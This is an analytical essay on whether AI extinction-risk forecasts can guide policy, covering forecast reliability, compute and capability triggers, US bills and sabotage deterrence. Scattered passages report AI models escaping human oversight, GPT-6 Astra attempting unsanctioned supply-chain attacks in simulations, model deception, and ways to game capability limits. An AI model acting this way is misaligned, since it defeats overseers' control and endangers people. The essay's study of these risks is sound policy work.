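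Some of the most alarming forecasts come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at 10% without proper safeguards, but described current risks as low (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Paul Christiano, another well-known AI safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

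### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

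Past cases are a good guide to risk in car insurance. An insurer that chose a different group of similar drivers might get an estimate 20% higher or lower, which is accurate enough for setting prices. For AI extinction, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of one, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

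A good theory can support a forecast of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often a large one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI catastrophe, which depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.

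That leaves personal judgment as the basis for these forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. For example, some imagined an AI persuading people to hand over critical systems, while others thought an AI would look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

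A good record on other questions might show whose judgment to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't expose someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Now suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

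- G's floor matters for only 1% of events.
- For those events, G's Brier score is worse than F's by about 0.00003 on average.
- Over all events, the gap is about 0.0000003 per question.
- Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, roughly a million times as much.

The number of questions needed to outweigh luck grows with the square of that ratio, so about a trillion questions would be needed. Under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, the number would be about a hundred million.

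That result depends on F and G answering different questions, nearly all about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same roughly 800 questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, F would come out ahead about 95% of the time. A test of that size is feasible and would expose people who exaggerate ordinary rare events, but it wouldn't expose someone who exaggerates only the danger from AI.

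Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect these forecasts to be exaggerated. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited, so a forecaster unsure between a low and a high figure has a reason to choose the high one.

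Finally, they argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, has to explain the ban to companies and researchers who would have benefited from the release. If the explanation is a probability that the forecaster can't justify, the government can't justify that probability either.

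Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the danger.

### Can a government avoid using a number?

A government that calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but readers can't tell whether the word means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve the label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. Because Khan gave a number, they could at least see how far their view was from hers.

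Forecasts can also be useful without an obvious set of past cases. On 15 December 2021 Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence against rejecting all probabilities for unusual events, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject them only for AI extinction. The Ukraine forecast differs from forecasts of AI extinction because countries had invaded their neighbours before and everyone could check the answer within a year.

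Defenders of forecasting also say that numbers help people find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* tested this with sceptics and worried forecasters whose estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. Neither group moved much towards the other. Answering one of the best short-term questions they found for bringing the groups closer would close only about one point of the gap. The medians were fairly close, at 30% and 40%, when the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and major declines in population or wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and whether it would amount to an existential catastrophe.

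A reader also objected, in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who want to limit freedom must justify their estimates, including against the objection that they are exaggerated. This rule is sensible when the harm from leaving people free falls mainly on themselves. But an AI developer may be imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, which reasonable people can also reject. The state has to let either developers or the public bear a burden, so the rule doesn't settle whose interests should prevail.

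The rule would also block much of ordinary government if it covered every disputed prediction. Central banks, for example, raise interest rates on forecasts that competent economists reject. Philosophers who defend such principles usually have religious and moral doctrines in mind, and are more willing to let governments rely on scientific methods. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that estimates of extinction risk from AI don't come from scientific methods, which is a stronger objection than saying that reasonable people disagree with the estimates.

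About two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to a poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). These figures show that a restriction might win public support, but they don't make the forecasts more accurate, since many respondents may be relying on the same few experts.

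A second reader noted that any forecast of AI catastrophe, high or low, depends on guesses about what governments and companies will do. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what governments do until they try to divert it, so astronomers can estimate the risk without human action and then how much a defence would reduce it. But AI development is itself human action, and companies already try to make their models controllable because customers want that. Some of the experts on the 2026 panel thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates are therefore not an argument against such rules, because they assume that governments will impose them.

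### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts much of the criticism but thinks governments can still use expert opinion. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and a person who guesses from the visible sides would say 1/3.

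Lohn recommends reporting the two ends as well as the guess. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports an outcome, here 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, here 4/6. The gap between them measures ignorance. An expert can express all this in three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). On Lohn's definition, the ordinary probability uses only the first two:

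probability = C / (C + N)

Two people can therefore agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn cites a study in which the worried group put the probability at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn constructed the example in the table to show one way of getting those figures.

| Group | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
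|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

Both groups have the same tiny amount of evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't, so a government could question the sceptics about that evidence. Lohn proposes that officials ask every expert how likely the event is and how strong the evidence is on each side.

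Lohn acknowledges that the method still relies on guesswork, because experts have to invent the three numbers. Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, since each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If each expert instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, a standard formula gives about 4%. A government that knew only the 15% and the 20% couldn't tell which result to use.

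A government using this approach must also decide how to act when it is ignorant. If it required strong evidence of danger, it would use Belief and do nothing in either case in the table. If it wanted to guard against anything it couldn't rule out, it would use Plausibility and act in both. Lohn notes that large Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policies. But Plausibility is high for almost any danger that nobody understands, so a government that always acted on it would restrict most new technologies.

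An alternative is to treat every possibility as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which humanity has several layers of protection against AI, and argues that indifference gives a higher probability of doom than it first seems to. People who claim to assume nothing can still reach very different numbers, because the result depends heavily on how the layers are related. If each of four layers has an even chance of failing, all four fail about 6% of the time when the failures are independent and 50% of the time when the layers always fail together.

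### When a restriction would be worth its cost

Kaplan's rule for courts weighed two mistakes. For a restriction that only reduces a risk, the comparison is between the cost of the restriction (C) and the harm it prevents on average. If the catastrophe would do H units of harm and the restriction removes a share r of the risk, it is worthwhile when the probability is high enough:

p > C / (r × H)

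Suppose the restriction does 1 unit of harm, human extinction does 1,000, and the restriction removes a fifth of the extinction risk. The threshold is then 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%, which lies between the two medians from 2022. The restriction would prevent 6 units of expected harm at the AI experts' 3%, but only 0.76 at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A government that accepted these costs would therefore have to choose between the two groups. But the costs are as uncertain as the probabilities.

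| Change to the example | New threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The restriction costs a tenth as much | 0.05% |
| The restriction costs five times as much | 2.5% |
| It removes a twentieth of the risk instead of a fifth | 2% |
| It adds half a percentage point of other catastrophic risk | 3% |
| Extinction is 1,000 times worse, because it also prevents all future lives | 0.0005% |

If 1,000 units of harm represent the deaths of all 8 billion people alive, the 1 unit assigned to the restriction represents 8 million deaths. That might be reasonable if the restriction delayed a medical revolution. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay to discoveries that would prevent an eighth of those deaths would result in about 7.5 million deaths. Someone who expects much less from AI medicine should assign the restriction far less harm, and might then support it even if they accepted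 the superforecasters' estimate.

How much risk a restriction removes depends on who obeys it. If one country limits its own companies while others continue, the danger may only move elsewhere. Two commercial AI forecasters, asked by Alexander, put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are campaigning for such a treaty, thought the question was too unlike the ones these systems had a proven record on, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that really challenged him.

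A restriction can also create danger. The 2026 panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, against 10% for one caused by AI. Suppose other causes account for 5%, and AI could have cut that by a tenth, perhaps by stopping a pandemic. A restriction that prevented this would add half a percentage point of risk, enough to raise the threshold to 3% and remove the case for restriction even at the AI experts' median. For restrictions to raise the risk overall, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, they would have to add more risk than this if the AI experts are right, but less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough if the superforecasters are right.

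The example also assumes that the government must decide now. Waiting for a warning is sometimes better, just as it can be before a military strike, although the usual advice is to restrict early because extinction is irreversible and a government can usually lift a restriction. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a smaller disaster that serves as a warning, and that no extinction happens without one. A restriction adopted after the warning removes only a tenth of the total risk, because it comes late. Restricting now has an average net benefit of 200p − 1. Waiting has an average net benefit of 100p − 0.2, since the government restricts only if the warning comes. Restricting now is better only if p is above 0.8%.

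A warning on that scale could realistically happen. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The threshold falls back to 0.5% if a catastrophe could arrive without warning, or if a late restriction would remove none of the risk.

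The last row of the table shows why Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If future generations count in full, a one in 200,000 chance of extinction is enough to justify the restriction, and nobody can tell that from a one in 20 million chance. The same reasoning would justify removing the restriction if there were a similarly tiny chance that it would cause extinction. A government can avoid basing policy on such numbers by ignoring effects it has no evidence for on either side. It can still consider a 3% estimate, since a 3% chance of 8 billion deaths is an enormous expected loss even without counting future generations.

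### The poor record of forecasts about AI

The 2026 panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Counting only deaths, that could be as little as a tenth as bad as extinction, which would cut H to 100 and raise the threshold to 5%. The experts put the probability at 2% if AI progress is slow, which is below the threshold, and at 10% if it is rapid, which is above it. If those were the only two possibilities, the restriction would be worthwhile when the chance of rapid progress exceeded 37.5%. The decision therefore depends partly on how fast AI progresses, and forecasts of that can be checked within a few years.

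Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, AI solved the one about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many such predictions with what happened. The table lists some of these predictions alongside two forecasts by the institute's panel.

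| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones around 2054 (AI researchers' median) | December 2024 | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 (panel experts' median) | 2025 | The same |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
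| By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success (panel experts' median) | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 60% estimate, and it notes that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The software forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The measurement that nearly reached that forecast came out while the survey was still open.

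The Millennium forecast alone doesn't prove much, but the misses are in the same direction. They aren't independent, since a forecaster who underestimates the general trend will be wrong about every test that depends on it. Yet underestimating the trend is also the error that matters for judging how likely rapid progress is.

Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who must use the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that forecasting experts usually do better than subject experts. Superforecasters have done worse on AI progress, which is a reason to give the AI experts' 3% estimate more weight than that advice suggests. It isn't a reason to adopt 3%, because the superforecasters' lower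 estimate may depend less on how fast AI improves than on how hard it is to kill everyone.

Forecasters have done better on AI's wider effects. Todd and most others correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. But *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) points out that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have been much less reliable on politics, geopolitics and culture. Any estimate of the chance of catastrophe requires both kinds of judgment, and a forecaster could correctly predict that AI will soon surpass the best scientists and still have little idea whether governments will keep control of it.

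### When the forecaster's maker has an interest

AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, and most of them run on models made by companies that a restriction would bind. For example, a regulator might use a forecaster built on Claude, which Anthropic makes, to judge the danger of Anthropic's next model.

Developers train models to sound measured, and the training text may include the developer's own account of its safety work. Either could lower a model's estimate of the risk without anyone intending it. The bias could also run the other way, since a developer may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or from a reputation for building something powerful. A regulator who doesn't know which way the bias runs can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points.

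Human insiders have similar conflicts. Hubinger works for a company that develops the technology he warns about, and a colleague resigned the same week over similar fears. But people can ask Hubinger for his reasons, look at his finances and notice if he quits. A machine's conflict is easier to miss because, as Alexander observes, people may accept a machine's number when they would suspect a human of choosing the same number for political reasons.

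A regulator could test for favouritism by giving the system the same safety results several times with the developers' names swapped. If the estimated danger fell whenever the results carried Anthropic's name, the regulator would know not to trust the system's forecasts about Anthropic. Comparing forecasts from different companies' systems would also help reveal favouritism. Neither check would detect a bias that all the companies' systems share, such as one against restrictions in general.

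Agreement between AI systems would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn from much of the same text, including the 2022 median forecasts of 3% and 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that human forecasters will start from those medians and adjust them slightly, so that estimates converge without new evidence. An AI forecaster that finds the medians in a web search could do the same.

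Regulators can reduce these problems by asking narrower questions, such as whether a model will pass a particular test of hacking skill by next June. The answer would come soon, so a company that skewed its system's forecasts would quickly have a poor record. Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of such milestones have a place in policy, if the tests reflect what AI can do outside the laboratory. They cite a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. The question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the forecast but thought it gave governments very little information.

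## What should trigger limits on AI development

A government can restrict AI development without first settling whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. It can write rules that take effect when something observable happens, such as a training run passing a certain size or a model breaking into a test network. The government would have to prove something different for each trigger.

| Trigger | What the government must prove | When it can prove it | The usual mistake |
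|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training used more than a set number of operations | During training | It burdens large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones |
| Measured capability | The model did something dangerous in a test | After training, ideally before release | It misses abilities that the test didn't bring out |
| Forecast of catastrophe | A disaster is likely enough to justify the limit | At any time | Nobody can tell whether the number was right |
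| Actual harm | People died or lost property, and the model contributed | Afterwards | It comes too late for the first victims |

Most laws and proposals combine these triggers. Computing power determines which companies have extra duties, and tests show which models need stronger safeguards. A finding of serious danger, which is a kind of forecast, allows the government to stop a model.

### Computing power as statistical evidence

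Developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, so the count is evidence of danger, much as a criminal record is evidence of future crime. The count places a model in the class of large models but doesn't show what that particular model can do.

The usual complaints about statistical evidence are weaker for computing-power thresholds. A company chooses how much computing power to use and knows the threshold in advance, so the rule meets Jorgensen's conditions that people know about a predictor and can control it. The consequences are also mild, because a company that crosses the threshold usually has to test and report.

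The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

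A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing in that notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. For example, a company whose training run went wrong might show that the model does badly on every relevant test. The Commission rejects arguments that lack enough support. It can also put a smaller model in the same category if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act thus uses the statistic to decide who must produce evidence, and the result depends on evidence about the particular model.

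California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European presumption but outside both state laws. The states reserve their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue shows who can afford to comply, but it is not evidence of danger. Illinois has a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a licence before release.

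A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as technology improves. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper chips also let more harmless projects cross it, which is a reason to raise it. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials had to consider both kinds of progress but could only raise the threshold. A small, efficient and dangerous model could then stay outside the law until Congress changed it.

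### What a test can replace

A capability trigger uses evidence about the model itself. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it "cannot rule out" this level, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI acted because it couldn't exclude the danger, which is a much lower standard of proof than a court's.

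On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published stronger evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range is a simulated company network, hardened and with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI concluded that the result supports the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

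The test was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Turning off safeguards makes sense for estimating what someone who stole the model could do. Because of the other two conditions, success in the test doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a company with a security team.

The chance of an AI-assisted disaster can be split into three parts:

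P(disaster) = P(the model can do it) × P(someone tries, if it can) × P(defences fail, if someone tries)

Suppose that before the test an official put these at 50%, 10% and 20%, for an overall chance of 1%. If the test proves the ability, the first part rises to 100% and the overall chance to 2%, but the other two parts are still guesses. A low price suggests that more people could try. AISI also found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did, which suggests that an attack may not need a human attacker. Neither result gives a probability for the real world.

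A failed test can reduce the forecast much more, to nearly zero, but only if the testers got the model to do its best. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges, which suggests a limit. Yet it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones, so the labels are a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below some level, which they can't do once it passes every available test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that "if a model can do this, then we will do that" policies depend on accurate evaluations, which it did not think were on track.

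Tests also go out of date quickly. *The Last Ones*, an easier AISI range, requires 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April, eight months before the Astra result on the harder network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In a year, task length would grow to about 2.8 times its starting length at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. A regulator that planned its safeguards around the first rate would have had far less time than it expected.

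### Waiting for harm

Harm that has already occurred is the firmest evidence of danger, and it removes most of the argument about probabilities. Small incidents usually come before large ones. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, citing incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. The coalition considered it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic" risks.

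The incidents show only that models sometimes get out of their developers' control, which is one step towards a catastrophe and one that sceptics had sometimes doubted. Nobody knows how many AI break-ins to expect for each disaster, whereas astronomers can infer the rate of large asteroid impacts from the rate of small ones.

A law can still use small incidents to trigger an investigation. The state laws count some events only if they cause actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares them with an earlier federal draft. The July FRONTIER text would require developers to report the theft of a model, a loss of control or certain deception by a model even if nobody was hurt, so officials could learn from near misses.

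Whether a law's limits apply also depends on how it adds up harm. The July text defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". Ten separate AI attacks that each did $200 million in damage would not qualify, even though the total would be $2 billion. The earlier federal draft had no single-incident requirement.

### Three bills in Congress

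By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the bills differ over who has to prove what.

| Bill | Who decides | What permits a block | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
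| FRONTIER (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Stated facts and reasons, with a technical assessment where official methods exist | Fast hearing, then federal court in Washington, D.C. |
| MONITOR | New Commerce regulator | The developer has no approval to release | Tests by independent organisations | General law on challenging federal agencies, unless the bill sets another route |
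| SAFE AI (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, judged against government standards | Tests by government staff inside the companies | "Due process", in the sponsors' words |

The general law in the table is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies sue over a federal agency's final decision. The judge usually asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily, and does not make a new decision about whether the model is dangerous.

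The July text of FRONTIER has the most detailed procedure. A licensed private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can then issue a 45-day provisional order or a 90-day final order, which requires a new finding for each renewal. At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

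The definitions are looser than the procedure. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of the listed harms, with no minimum probability, and an imminent one is a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, "imminent" describes the risk, not the disaster, so a model that today carries a 1% risk of a disaster in five years arguably carries a present risk. The Secretary could then prove the finding conclusively without settling whether 1% is enough, just as a Texas jury can be certain that there is "a probability" of future violence without settling how high it must be. A court might instead require the disaster itself to be close, which would make the power hard to use in time.

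For routine assessments, the text comes close to the weighing of harms that John Kaplan proposed for trials. Verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The question is sensible, but verifiers would have to answer it with the estimates that experts dispute by a factor of a hundred. If a model failed the comparison but posed no emergency, the July text would rely mainly on the verifier's recommendations and published reports.

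Democratic representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. It would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have overridden state rules on the same subjects.

**MONITOR.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator that can't decide could withhold approval, so uncertainty would count against the developer. A good argument for this is that the developer holds most of the evidence about its model, and a court may reasonably distrust a party that fails to produce evidence it could easily get. The disadvantage is that harmless models would have to wait for approval too.

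Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Senators had already complained about that practice in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), partly because the standards for judging a national-security risk were opaque. Published licensing standards would at least give a refused company something to argue against. Licensing would also need enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on another proposal for testing before release, notes that such a requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than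 a new private testing industry.

The SAFE AI draft, from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), one sponsor describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Because this last power doesn't depend on any finding about a particular model, officials would have to justify it with a forecast about rapid progress in general.

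The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would by then be about 14 times what it was when the law passed.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. The numerical thresholds are almost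 the same as FRONTIER's, so much of the difference must lie in the procedure and in the government's other powers.

### Limits that the laboratories propose

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and before passing each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than give up human control.

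The proposal needs a single scale for ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in a passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that gave each of them a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is a form of the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses for forecasters, so it takes little computation and is hard to improve by luck.

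Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting the next word, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

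Kaplan's objection would apply to almost any single measure that companies know they must stay under. A set of tests is harder to game, particularly if outsiders keep some of them secret, but then somebody has to decide how many failures should trigger a limit. The proposal also depends on voluntary agreement, so a company that stayed out, or a government with its own project, would face no limit.

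### Sabotaging a rival's project

The most extreme response is to stop somebody else's AI project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states will not tolerate one state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, because they lose their security if it succeeds and everybody may be in danger if the developers lose control of the system. The paper therefore predicts that rivals will threaten sabotage, from secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that the threat would discourage such attempts. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear what would provoke each kind of response and build data centres away from cities.

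Detection is a serious difficulty. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Suppose spies watch 20 foreign projects, one of which is a real bid, and have an 80% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. On average they flag 0.8 real bids and 1.9 others, so only about 30% of the flags are right. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reply that AI companies keep secrets badly, which makes spying easier. But a company that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to improve its security and hide its work.

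*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025) questions whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A state can harden its computers or spread them over many sites, so an attacker may not know whether sabotage will work or how the victim will respond. Suppose a strike on a nuclear power's data centre had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people. The expected loss would be 10 million deaths. If the project carried the whole 3% risk of extinction that AI experts estimated in 2022, and the strike removed a fifth of that risk, it would save 48 million lives on average. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would save only 6 million. The case for sabotage therefore depends on estimates of extinction risk, which are among the least reliable numbers in the debate.

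International law is another obstacle. Training a model isn't an armed attack, so bombing a data centre to prevent a future danger would be preventive force, which few international lawyers accept. Secret interference with a training run might not count as force, but many lawyers would still consider it a violation of the other state's sovereignty.

A treaty could replace the spies' forecast with a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track AI chips to check compliance. The European threshold is ten times higher, and crossing it leads to more tests, whereas crossing this one would breach the treaty. Inspectors would have to prove only that a run was too large, much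 as police have to prove only that a driver was speeding. The parties would still need a forecast to justify the rule, but they would accept that forecast when they signed.

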